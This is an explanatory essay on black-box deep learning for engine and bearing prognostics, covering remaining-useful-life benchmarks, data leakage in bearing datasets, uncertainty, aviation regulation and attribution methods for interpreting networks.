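# Black-box deep learning in prognostics, and whether uncertainty estimates can stand in for interpretability

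## Prognostics, remaining useful life and deep learning

Prognostics is the branch of engineering that predicts when a component or system will stop performing its function. It estimates remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of operating cycles left before failure. For an aircraft engine, a cycle is one flight. In a tutorial from its Prognostics Center of Excellence, NASA (2010) notes that the estimate depends on the part's future load and environment, a condition that shorter definitions omit. An engine's RUL therefore changes if an airline moves the engine to longer routes.

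The PHM Challenge (2008), a prediction contest that set the pattern for much later work, used "failure" in a milder sense than the word suggests. On the contest's question page, the organisers told entrants that a failed unit has reached a limit for safe operation, much like a tyre worn down to its wear bars.

In research, deep neural networks now produce many of these estimates. They calculate an RUL from sensor readings without an explanation that an engineer could check, which is a problem where a wrong figure can lead to deaths. Some researchers argue that engineers can trust a network they do not understand if each prediction comes with a sound measure of uncertainty. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the networks predict and from which data.

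*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026), a review of 212 studies, distinguishes four tasks: fault detection, diagnosis, health assessment and prognosis. Suppose an engine's exhaust gas is hotter than it should be. Fault detection determines whether anything is wrong. Diagnosis traces the heat to a cause, such as worn blades in the high-pressure turbine. Health assessment estimates how worn the blades are, and prognosis estimates the engine's remaining useful life (RUL), in this case the number of flights left. A mechanic can confirm a diagnosis by opening the engine, but the only direct way to check an RUL estimate is to keep flying until the engine fails.

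For a long time, most maintenance was done without such forecasts. Under scheduled maintenance, a workshop replaces a part after a fixed number of hours or flights, regardless of its condition, and so discards sound parts and misses those that wear out early. Condition-based maintenance waits for a measurement, such as vibration or temperature, to cross a threshold. Predictive maintenance acts on an estimate of when the part will fail, which leaves time to order a replacement and book a hangar. Only this last strategy needs an RUL estimate, and in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023) treat reliable prognostic algorithms as essential to its economics.

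### From sensor readings to one number

Basora and colleagues tested their networks on simulated turbofans, the ordinary jet engines of airliners, which consist of a fan, compressors, a combustion chamber and turbines. At each time step the record holds 18 values. Four describe the flight (altitude, Mach number, throttle position and temperature at the fan inlet), and fourteen come from sensors in the engine, including shaft speed and temperatures between the stages. The researchers kept one reading every ten seconds and rescaled each channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a temperature in the hundreds would not outweigh a Mach number below one. They then slid a window of 30 readings along the record. Each window covers five minutes of flight and contains 18 × 30 = 540 numbers. Its label, which the networks learn to estimate, is the number of flights the engine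 had left at that moment.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and passes it through a simple non-linear function, which in this network returns zero for a negative sum and returns a positive sum unchanged. The 540 readings enter at the first layer and the RUL comes out of the last. "Deep" means that there are many layers between them. Training starts with more or less random weights. A program compares the network's output for a window with the true label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times over all the windows.

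This network has about 187,000 weights, and its layers slide filters of several widths along the window so that both brief jumps and slow drifts affect the result. The weights stay fixed after training. Given five minutes of readings from a new engine, the network outputs a number, such as 40.

Basora and colleagues trained on 238,182 such windows from 33 engines. All the windows from one engine share its history of wear, so the effective sample size for learning how engines differ is closer to 33 than to 238,182.

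### The simulated engines

Training a deep learning model to predict remaining useful life requires run-to-failure data, which are sensor readings from machines operated until they failed. Hardly anyone has such data. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao et al., 2021) gives three reasons: safety-critical machines seldom fail, operators replace parts well before they might fail, and manufacturers fear the legal consequences of sharing records of the failures that do occur. Researchers have turned to simulation instead, especially NASA's Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation, which gave the C-MAPSS dataset its name.

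In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) generated the data by starting each simulated engine at a random level of wear, then imposing an exponentially growing loss of flow and efficiency on one or more of its parts. A health index, defined as the smallest of several operating margins, fell as the damage grew, and the engine counted as failed when the index reached zero. According to NASA's catalogue entry, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, the data contain one snapshot per flight. Training records run until failure, while test records stop earlier, and the task is to predict how many flights remained. In *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, Ramasso and Saxena (2014) list the four subsets as follows.

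| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

Arias Chao and colleagues created the newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, which contains 128 engines in eight sets, with seven failure modes. They fed the simulator with flights recorded aboard a real commercial jet, so each cycle is a whole flight with climb, cruise and descent. They also tied the start of a fault to the engine's past use. Each component has a randomly drawn limit on the total energy it can absorb, and abnormal wear begins once it passes that limit. In one set, a long-haul engine reached this point after 19 flights and a short-haul engine after 36.

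From then on damage grows roughly as exp(at^b) − 1, where t is the number of flights since the fault began, a is between 0.001 and 0.003, and b is between 1.4 and 1.6. With values in the middle of those ranges, the damage is about 0.065 after ten flights and 0.66 after forty, so most of the evidence of a coming failure appears late.

A new engine's sensors look much the same whether it has 150 flights left or 250, so a network trained to tell the two apart would mostly be fitting noise. Researchers using C-MAPSS therefore usually cap the labels, training the network on min(RUL, 125) instead of the true RUL. The label stays at 125 through early life and then counts down to zero, so an output of 125 means "125 or more". Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, note that the cap directs training towards late life, where degradation is clearer. It also makes part of the task easy. Hakyemez and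 Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, counted 39 to 49 per cent of C-MAPSS training observations at the cap, where the right answer is always 125.

Studies on N-CMAPSS do not agree on a cap. Basora and colleagues held each engine's label flat until the flight on which the simulator started the fault, which airlines do not know for real engines. Cheng and Miao chose a separate cap for each data set, between 28 and 43 flights in their main experiment, and found other studies that used caps of 65 or 120, or no early cap. Those studies also differ in which sensors they use and how much of the data they keep. Cheng and Miao conclude that the published results should not be treated as a single leaderboard, which seems right.

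Most of the evidence in this field comes from simulated engines. Hakyemez and Gökhan cite an estimate that only about 24 per cent of the data in recent literature comes from machines in operation. They also ran the same five types of model on C-MAPSS and on 2,444 hard drives that had failed in working data centres. The best models accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in RUL on the simulated engines, but only about 34 per cent on the drives. Some of that gap surely reflects how abruptly disks can fail. But simulated data is also cleaner than real data in ways that directly affect uncertainty estimates. Arias Chao and colleagues had no real data from which to measure sensor noise, so they added Gaussian noise (the familiar bell curve) at a level in line with published figures. A network that assumes Gaussian noise will probably look better on such data than on data from real engines.

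### What the networks displaced

Before deep learning, engineers had two main ways to estimate RUL. One was to write physical equations for how a crack lengthens or a bearing wears under load, and run them forward to the point of failure. Braun and colleagues credit such models with accuracy, robustness and interpretability. But the models require complete knowledge of the system and a great deal of work, and each fits only one kind of machine.

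The other route was statistical. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, trace it back more than two decades, through Bayesian linear regression for turbofans and Gaussian process regression for batteries. These methods give a spread of possible values along with the estimate, whereas an ordinary neural network gives only the estimate. The recent interest in uncertainty is therefore partly an effort to recover information that the earlier methods provided.

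Neural networks came second and third in the 2008 contest. According to Ramasso and Saxena, the winners picked seven of the 21 sensors by hand because their trends were consistent, condensed them into a health curve for each engine, and matched every test engine against a library of past ones. Basora and colleagues attribute the later spread of deep networks to their better performance on complex data and their ability to extract useful features from raw, high-dimensional readings without anyone choosing them by hand.

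The benchmark results only partly support this. The usual measure is root-mean-square error, which gives the typical size of a miss in cycles, with large misses weighted more heavily. On FD002 and FD004, where six operating conditions mask the wear, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) lists errors of 14.79 and 14.25 for a recent transformer, a network that relates every time step in the window to every other. An older recurrent network, which processes the steps in order, had errors of 29.67 and 31.84. The advantage shrinks on the easier subsets. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) reports, in its survey of results, an error of 7.95 on FD003 for a model built from many small decision trees, against 11.02 for a leading transformer. Preprocessing differs between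 papers, so these comparisons are rough. Still, when Hakyemez and Gökhan tuned five model types under identical rules, the simpler ones often beat the deeper ones.

The contest design is another reason to be cautious about claims that deep learning has displaced physics-based models. The organisers deliberately withheld what the machine was and what its sensors measured, so a physics-based model had nothing to work with. Yet they conceded on the PHM Challenge page that domain knowledge gives superior results wherever people apply it. The success of networks on this kind of data shows that they do well when only sensor records are available, but not that they beat a good physical model of a known engine.

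### Early and late errors

Root-mean-square error treats a prediction 20 flights too low and one 20 flights too high as equally bad. For an engine they are plainly not, and the 2008 organisers chose a score that reflects this. Let d be the predicted RUL minus the true RUL. A negative d means that the model placed the failure too early, a positive d that it placed it too late. Each engine contributes

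- exp(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative (early),
- exp(d/10) − 1 if d is positive (late),

and the total is the sum over all engines, with zero as a perfect result. An early error of 20 cycles costs exp(20/13) − 1, or about 3.7 points. A late error of 20 cycles costs exp(2) − 1, about 6.4.

Because the penalty is exponential, the gap between early and late predictions widens as errors grow. A 40-cycle error adds about 21 points if early and 54 if late. A single engine predicted 60 cycles late adds about 402 points, as much as 63 engines predicted 20 cycles late. By the figures in Ramasso and Saxena, the winning entry in 2008 scored 5,636 over 435 engines, or about 13 points per engine, with an average miss of about 16 cycles. A miss of that size adds only 2.4 points if early and 4 if late, so a minority of large misses must have supplied most of the total. The score therefore largely measures how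 badly a model does on its worst engines. That is reasonable for a safety metric, but it makes small differences between published scores hard to interpret.

### What a single number hides

Instead of a single RUL estimate for an engine, such as 40 cycles, a network could give a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the RUL. A common summary of this distribution is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. A 95 per cent interval of 40 ± 13 cycles means that the true figure should fall between 27 and 53 in 95 cases out of 100. Nemani and colleagues give the example of a bearing with 120 ± 15 weeks left, and explain that if the distribution is Gaussian, the half-width of a 95 per cent interval is about 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation for the engine is therefore about 6.6 cycles. Part of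 the spread comes from noise and part from gaps in what the network has learned.

Suppose the next convenient date for an engine change is 30 flights away. For the same point estimate of 40 flights, the chance that the engine fails before then is about 7 per cent if the interval is ±13, about 26 per cent if it is ±30, and negligible if it is ±3.

A bare figure can also hide a built-in safety margin. A model tuned to the asymmetric score should predict somewhat below the middle of its distribution, because the score penalizes late errors more heavily, and the 2008 winners limited their highest predictions for that reason. A planner who receives only the figure cannot tell whether it already includes a margin or whether they need to subtract one.

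The distribution can also have more than one peak. If the readings fit a compressor fault and a fan fault equally well, and the compressor fault would leave 20 flights and the fan fault 60, the average is 40, which neither fault would produce.

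## Why an opaque model is hard to trust with a maintenance decision

When a neural network predicts that an engine will fail in 40 flights, the airline has to decide when to send it for maintenance. A wrong decision is expensive. Engines account for roughly half of airline maintenance spending, as Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, and an engine that stays in service too long can endanger the aircraft. The planner can see the sensor readings and the prediction, but not how the network got from one to the other. Engineers call such a model a black box, a phrase they use for at least three problems that need different remedies.

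### Three senses of "black box"

Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. An airline that buys engine monitoring as a service may never see the formula behind the alerts, even if it is only a linear function of two temperatures. Disclosing the formula removes this kind of opacity completely, because anyone can then check it with a calculator.

Other models are too complex to follow. The network that Basora and colleagues trained has about 187,000 weights, and an engineer could read all of them without learning why it estimated 40 flights for this engine. Shukla, Fan and Jennions (2020), in *Opportunities for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Predictive Maintenance*, observe that people can understand the mathematics behind such networks and still lack any usable insight into their outputs. Rule-based models can also be too complex to follow. Henry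 and colleagues calculate that a model that sorts each of 13 sensors into three levels would need 3^13, or 1,594,323, rules to cover every combination. Each rule would be easy to read, but nobody could keep track of them all.

A model can also depend on quantities that have no engineering meaning. The layers of a deep network condense the readings into intermediate values, called features, and the last layer computes the RUL from those. An engineer would like one feature to track the efficiency of the compressor and another the wear of the turbine. According to Henry and colleagues, researchers who probe these features commonly find that they correlate with remaining life in general, not with the state of any particular part. This is to be expected, because training penalises only errors in the RUL and does nothing to separate the compressor from the turbine. Small models can have the same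 defect. A formula with three inputs is easy to follow, but it does not help a mechanic find the fault if each input is an unnamed blend of fourteen sensors.

Airlines can deal with a model's secrecy through contracts that require disclosure. But even full disclosure doesn't make a deep network less complex or give meaning to its internal values, so these objections to using one in maintenance are harder to overcome.

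### Trust and trustworthiness

Discussions of black boxes often conflate trustworthiness and trust. A model is trustworthy for a task if it does that task reliably in the conditions where people will use it. A user trusts the model if they are willing to act on its output without checking it by other means.

People's trust in a model may not match its accuracy. If a model always predicts failure far too early, the airline removes every engine before it fails, and the planners come to trust worthless predictions. If a sound model raises three false alarms in its first month, the mechanics may well stop acting on its alerts, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

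Shukla and colleagues argue that users will not adopt a model they do not trust, and that trust grows when users know how the system reached its recommendation. This is plausible, but an explanation can raise trust without changing the network or its errors. An explanation makes the decision safer only if it helps the user tell good predictions from bad ones, and the same is true of an uncertainty estimate. Shukla and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the models themselves. Some of the correlations that deep networks learn are wrong, and developers have trouble finding and fixing these faults when they cannot see which correlations a network uses.

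### What a maintainer needs to know before acting

Henry and colleagues describe three questions that arise when an engine alert comes in at the gate: how much life remains, which module is wearing out, and whether the answer can support a decision about airworthiness. Most research has gone into the first. A maintainer who has to act on the alert needs answers to a somewhat longer list:

- How reliable is this particular prediction?
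- Which part is failing, and why? A worn compressor and a damaged fan can both leave an engine with 40 flights.
- Is the engine at fault, or a sensor, or the model? To a network, a temperature probe that has drifted upwards may look much like a worn turbine.
- What should the workshop repair? The workshop has to order parts and decide how far to strip the engine before it arrives.
- Who answers for an error? A person signs the aircraft back into service, and with an opaque model that person vouches for a judgement they could not examine.

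A maintainer cannot answer any of these questions from a bare RUL estimate. In the case of the drifting probe, a maintainer who knew that the short estimate rested mostly on one exhaust temperature could check that probe against its neighbours, or against the other engine on the same aircraft, in a few minutes. Without that knowledge, they have to inspect the whole engine or ignore the alert. Henry and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly one signalled fault in six closes as "no fault found", meaning that the mechanics looked and found nothing wrong. Some of those alerts were presumably false, and others may have been correct but too vague for anyone to locate the fault.

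Only the question about reliability is about probability. Because the others concern causes and responsibility, a measure of uncertainty may not be able to answer them. Several explanation methods are designed to answer the questions about causes, with mixed success.

### Bearings, and the right answer for the wrong reason

The more serious worry about opacity is that a network may do well in tests for reasons that will not hold in service. The clearest evidence comes from fault diagnosis in rolling bearings, where researchers have tested networks for years on a dataset from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU).

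A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn on balls that run between an inner and an outer ring, known as races. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how engineers at Case Western Reserve University made the data. They used electrical sparks to cut pits 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch in diameter into the inner race, the outer race or a ball. They then mounted each damaged bearing in an electric motor and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads, from zero to three horsepower. A model's task is to identify the fault from the vibration.

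The dataset has just one bearing for each combination of fault type, size and location, and the engineers reused it at every load. It has only one pair of healthy bearings. If researchers cut the recordings into short windows and assign these at random to training and test sets, pieces of the same ten seconds end up in both. Training on some loads and testing on another is more careful, but the same bearings still appear in both sets. A network can then score well by learning each bearing's vibration pattern and label, without learning what damaged outer races have in common. Statisticians call this data leakage, meaning that the training data contain clues to the test answers that would not be available in real use.

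Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, proposed dividing the data by fault size, which also keeps each faulty bearing on one side of the train-test split. Rosa and colleagues report that the accuracy of leading networks on a seven-way diagnosis fell from 95 to 53 per cent. Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, compared a random split with one that separated the faulty bearings, and found a smaller drop for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier. Neither team could remove the leak entirely, because the only healthy pair of bearings had to appear in both training and testing.

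In these comparisons, moving bearings out of the training set also leaves the network with fewer bearings to learn from, which alone could lower its score. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed this confound by training a network once, fixing it, and changing only the test recordings. They trained each network on three recordings, one for each type of fault, all at the same load and fault size. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random recording with the fault than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The networks averaged 100 per cent on the same bearings at other loads and 63 per cent on other bearings.

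*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) found a similar gap with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally and falls with both missed and false detections.

| Study | Model and measure | Bearings seen in training | Other bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendriks and colleagues | Deep networks, accuracy | 95% | 53% |
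| Abburi and colleagues | Naive Bayes, accuracy | 85.8% | 69.5% |
| Vieira and colleagues | Fixed deep networks, area under ROC curve | 100% | 63.2% |
| Knap and colleagues | Best deep network in each test, macro-F1 | 1.000 | 0.512 |

The last row compares a test with four classes to one with three, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. It also makes the networks look better than any single network did, because it shows the best score in each test and those scores came from different networks. The convolutional network that scored 1.000 across loads scored only about 0.25 on new fault instances, below the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing among three equally common classes.

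Vieira and colleagues then examined one of their networks, which had perfect scores on the bearings it was trained on. On other bearings it scored 94.8 per cent for inner-race faults, 78.7 for ball faults and only 53.9, barely better than guessing, for outer-race faults. The team identified the features that most influenced each diagnosis and compared their values across recordings. The values were very similar when the same bearing ran at different loads, but often quite different between bearings with the same race fault. Much of what the network used as evidence of a damaged race was therefore specific to one bearing.

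They also built an artificial case in which the right answer was known. Each simulated bearing had three features that indicated a fault, buried in noise, and a much stronger feature that identified the bearing but was unrelated to faults. They calculated from the amount of noise that no classifier could exceed 90.3 per cent accuracy without memorising bearings. A logistic regression beat that limit when the test included bearings from the training set. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than the regression once training covered four or more bearings, so the test with shared bearings had also ranked the wrong model first.

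The CWRU results do not fully isolate the effect, because a new bearing in that dataset usually also has a new fault size, which may account for some of the drop. The effect also varies between datasets. With raw vibration as input, Vieira and colleagues measured 54 per cent on unseen bearings from Paderborn University and 87 per cent when the test included known bearings under a new operating condition. On University of Ottawa data, the corresponding figures were 87 and 90 per cent.

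The flawed tests are nonetheless the norm. Vieira and colleagues cite reviews that found 40 of 41 CWRU studies from 2008 to 2020 open to this kind of bias. They also examined 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no method. All but one reported results of 97 per cent or higher.

The problem also affects research on uncertainty. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026), an ensemble of models scored 100 per cent on three of four held-out CWRU loads. The paper treats this as a sign that the faults in the dataset are easy to separate, but given what Vieira and colleagues found, the reuse of the same bearings is at least as likely an explanation. The paper correctly concludes that CWRU used in this way provides no evidence about uncertainty estimates, because when a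 model makes no errors, there are none for the estimates to flag.

Opacity is less to blame for this than it first appears. Researchers exposed the leak by changing the test set, without looking inside the networks, and naive Bayes benefited from it as well. Better testing would have caught the problem in models of any kind. But a test only catches a false clue if someone thinks to remove that clue from the test data, and in this field most people did not for more than a decade. The score did not show what it was based on, but someone who could see the reasons for a model's output would have had a second chance to notice the false clue.

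RUL estimation is somewhat better protected from this leak, because the C-MAPSS test sets, used as issued, contain different engines from the training sets. Researchers who split run-to-failure records themselves do not have that protection. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, trained one network to classify the stage of a fault and estimate RUL together. With careless splitting, its classification accuracy could reach 99.9 per cent, when its true accuracy was 20 to 60 per cent. To prevent this, they cut each record into long chunks and assign each whole chunk to either the training set or the test set. This stops windows from overlapping across the two sets, but chunks from the same machine can still end up in both. That is unavoidable for the bearing data, which come from a single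 test run.

### How long a good record takes to build

A defender of black boxes might reply that a model's reasons do not matter if its results are good enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. By this argument, an airline has no reason to care how a model works if the model has never missed a failure.

The reply is fair in principle, and the difficulty is a practical one. Call it a dangerous miss when an engine is close to failure and the model places the failure safely in the future. Let p be the true share of such engines that the model misses. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the airline needs enough cases that a model with p = 0.001 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

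0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The same sum for other miss rates gives the following.

| Claim about the miss rate | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Testing n cases without a miss rules out miss rates above about 3/n. If the model misses one engine, ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 cases instead of about 3,000.

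Benchmarks are far smaller than this. If a model handled all 100 test engines in FD001 without a dangerous miss, we could conclude only that its miss rate is below about 3 per cent. No dangerous misses on all 707 test engines in C-MAPSS would lower that limit to about 1 in 240. Having thousands of sensor windows does not help, because each engine still counts only once.

Real failures accumulate even more slowly. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, name the shortage of real run-to-failure data as the greatest threat to the data-driven approach. An airline with 500 engines, of which 2 per cent come close to a certain kind of failure each year, would collect ten cases a year and need 300 years to reach 3,000. Pooling data across airlines would shorten this a great deal, but the engines, the routes and the model would have to stay roughly the same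 in the meantime. Strictly speaking, a retrained network has different weights, so its record starts again.

An airline that acts on a prediction also loses the chance to see whether it was right. If the airline removes an engine because the model predicts ten more flights, nobody finds out whether the engine would have failed on the eleventh. A workshop that strips the engine can judge whether the wear was real, but it cannot tell how many flights were left.

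Engineers can simulate thousands of failures to get enough cases, but the resulting bound then applies only to the simulator. They can also accept a looser bound when less is at stake. If a miss only means a delayed flight, 59 clean cases may be enough. The calculation also assumes that the test record is the only evidence, but understanding how a model works can provide more. If an engineer can see that a model shortens its estimate as exhaust temperature rises, for a fault known to raise that temperature, they have a reason to believe it beyond its test record. Such a model still needs testing, but the tests no longer have to supply all the evidence.

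### False alerts and the limits operators set

Missed failures endanger passengers, but maintenance crews deal with false alerts far more often. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance and repair firms were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts when failures are rare. Suppose one engine check in 1,000 involves a developing failure, and a model catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of healthy engines. In 100,000 checks, it will flag 99 failing engines and 999 healthy ones, so only about one alert in eleven is genuine. Experience gives a mechanic reason to distrust the next alert, but ignoring all the alerts would mean missing 99 failures. An opaque model makes this worse because it gives the mechanic no way to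 tell which alerts are genuine.

The industry also does not agree on what a good alert is. According to Boeing, no industry standards cover a predictive alert from start to finish, and the parties involved may want to optimise different things. For instance, an airline short of spare engines might prefer fewer alerts, while a manufacturer that has promised a certain number of flying hours might want every possible warning.

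AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) reports on a November 2026 panel in Miami at which Matt Liotta, chief business officer of the charter firm FlyExclusive, spoke about AI in general. He said that some things in the business have to be right 100 per cent of the time and that AI never will be. If a runway clearance had the number missing, he said, a person would not guess it, but an AI model would produce one. Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor, who has used neural networks for about 30 years, prefers simpler tools for many jobs. He makes go/no-go decisions with a support vector model, an older kind of classifier, and uses ordinary statistical regression for other tasks "because it works consistently".

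Liotta considered complacency the greater danger. He said that users check the answers at first, but then "you get a little bit lazy because it's always right", until someone further down the line finds an error. His rule is that whoever passes on an AI's output must take responsibility for it.

The panel mostly discussed charter operations and generative AI, so its views apply only partly to engine prognostics. The demand for 100 per cent would also rule out human inspectors, since they miss things too. Liotta's account of complacency is more useful. He describes trust growing out of a run of correct answers, and the calculation above shows how little a short run can establish. His rule about ownership also settles who answers for an error, but it places a heavy responsibility on someone who cannot check the output.

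### What regulators and standards ask

Airliner maintenance follows an approved programme, so an airline cannot skip an inspection just because a model predicts that the part is sound. The airline needs maintenance credit, also called airworthiness credit, which is permission to use a monitoring system to meet a maintenance requirement.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advisory Circular 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, with an editorial update in December 2025), guides operators in developing a programme that covers onboard sensors, data transmission, analysis and the decision about airworthiness. The circular is guidance and has no legal force of its own. The authorisation that goes with it, announced in the FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec/LOA D302, Integrated Aircraft Health Management Program* (2022), is optional,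 and no airline has to use predictive monitoring. But the authorisation is how commercial operators get to use such a programme to meet maintenance requirements, as AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs* (2022) explains.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Public comments on the first closed in March 2026, but the agency had not responded to them by September, so the proposal is not yet binding. In June 2026, EASA also released a new edition of its AI concept paper, which extends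 its work to more advanced automation.

The engineering body SAE publishes recommended practices, which companies follow voluntarily unless a contract or a regulator requires them. ISO 13381-1, the international guideline on machine prognostics, is also voluntary. SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems For Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) sets out a process for the entire health-management system, on the aircraft and on the ground. The integrity SAE asks for depends on what could happen to the aircraft if the system were wrong, and the document includes a checklist for applying this principle. A companion document for engines, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, leaves the applicant and the regulator to agree on the level of criticality and the means of reducing risk. SAE's *Validation and Verification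 of Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems* (2024) calls for an end-to-end evaluation of the system and tells users to first establish its intended use and how critical that use is.

The SAE documents start from the consequences of an error, so a black box is easiest to justify where those consequences are small or someone can verify the output. The first monitoring tasks approved for the Boeing 787 fit that pattern. According to Boeing, they include checks of tyre pressure, brake wear and fuel filters, all of which a mechanic can confirm on the aircraft.

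## What interpretability offers a maintenance engineer

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. An engineer can get it by using a model that people can follow from the start, such as a short set of rules about named temperatures and pressures. Anyone who reads those rules correctly knows how the model produced its estimate. An engineer can also keep the opaque network and run a separate calculation afterwards that describes what it did, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. That description can be wrong, because it is separate from the calculation that produced the estimate.

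Most post-hoc explanations of RUL networks are attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one prediction. For a window of sensor readings, the scores form a grid of sensors against time, usually coloured as a heat map. How the scores are calculated determines whether an engineer can safely read the bright cells as the places where the engine is wearing out.

### Four ways to score a sensor reading

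The gradient, meaning how much the predicted RUL changes when one reading changes slightly, is an obvious way to score that reading's importance, but it can be zero for a reading that affects the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A network trained on capped RUL labels probably has similar flat stretches throughout an engine's early life.

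Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradients on the way from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, x is the window of readings, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. In practice, a program blends the two windows in a few dozen steps, takes the gradient at each step and averages the results. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Suppose the network predicts 110 flights for a baseline of average readings and 40 for the engine at the gate. The scores then sum to −70. If the scores for the exhaust temperature cells sum to −45, an engineer would conclude that hot exhaust lowered the estimate by 45 flights compared with an average engine. This figure depends on the choice of baseline.

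Occlusion is simpler. A program sets a few consecutive readings from one sensor to a neutral value, runs the network again, records how much the prediction changes, and repeats this for the next group of readings. An engineer can read a result as, for example, "without these readings, the estimate would have been 15 flights longer".

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Starting from the baseline, a program switches the readings to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the prediction. A reading's score is its average effect over every possible order of switching. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the total change in the prediction. SHAP, the usual implementation, has to approximate them because a window with thousands of cells has far too many orders to try.

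Attention maps exist only for transformers. For each time step in the window, a transformer calculates weights that sum to one and set how much it draws on the other steps. A program can read these weights without extra computation. They might show that the network drew mostly on the last five flights, but not whether those flights raised or lowered the estimate. In their usual form, they also do not distinguish one sensor from another.

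The methods can disagree even about a model that is easy to understand. Suppose an engine's RUL is 125 flights minus the larger of two losses, one from compressor wear and one from turbine wear. If the compressor loss is 60 flights and the turbine loss is 80, the RUL is 45. Three of the methods, using a healthy engine as the baseline, score the two parts as follows.

| Method | Compressor | Turbine | Sum |
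|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | −80 | −80 |
| Shapley values | −30 | −50 | −80 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −20 | −20 |

None of these is a mistake. Integrated Gradients increases both losses from zero together, and the turbine's is larger throughout. Occlusion removes one loss at a time, and removing the turbine's raises the RUL only to the 65 flights that the compressor allows. Sundararajan and colleagues admit, for a similar case, that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". Their proof that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties does not settle which answer to prefer, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such proofs fix the class of methods in advance. A mechanic who took the compressor's score of zero to mean it was healthy would return an engine to service with a badly worn compressor.

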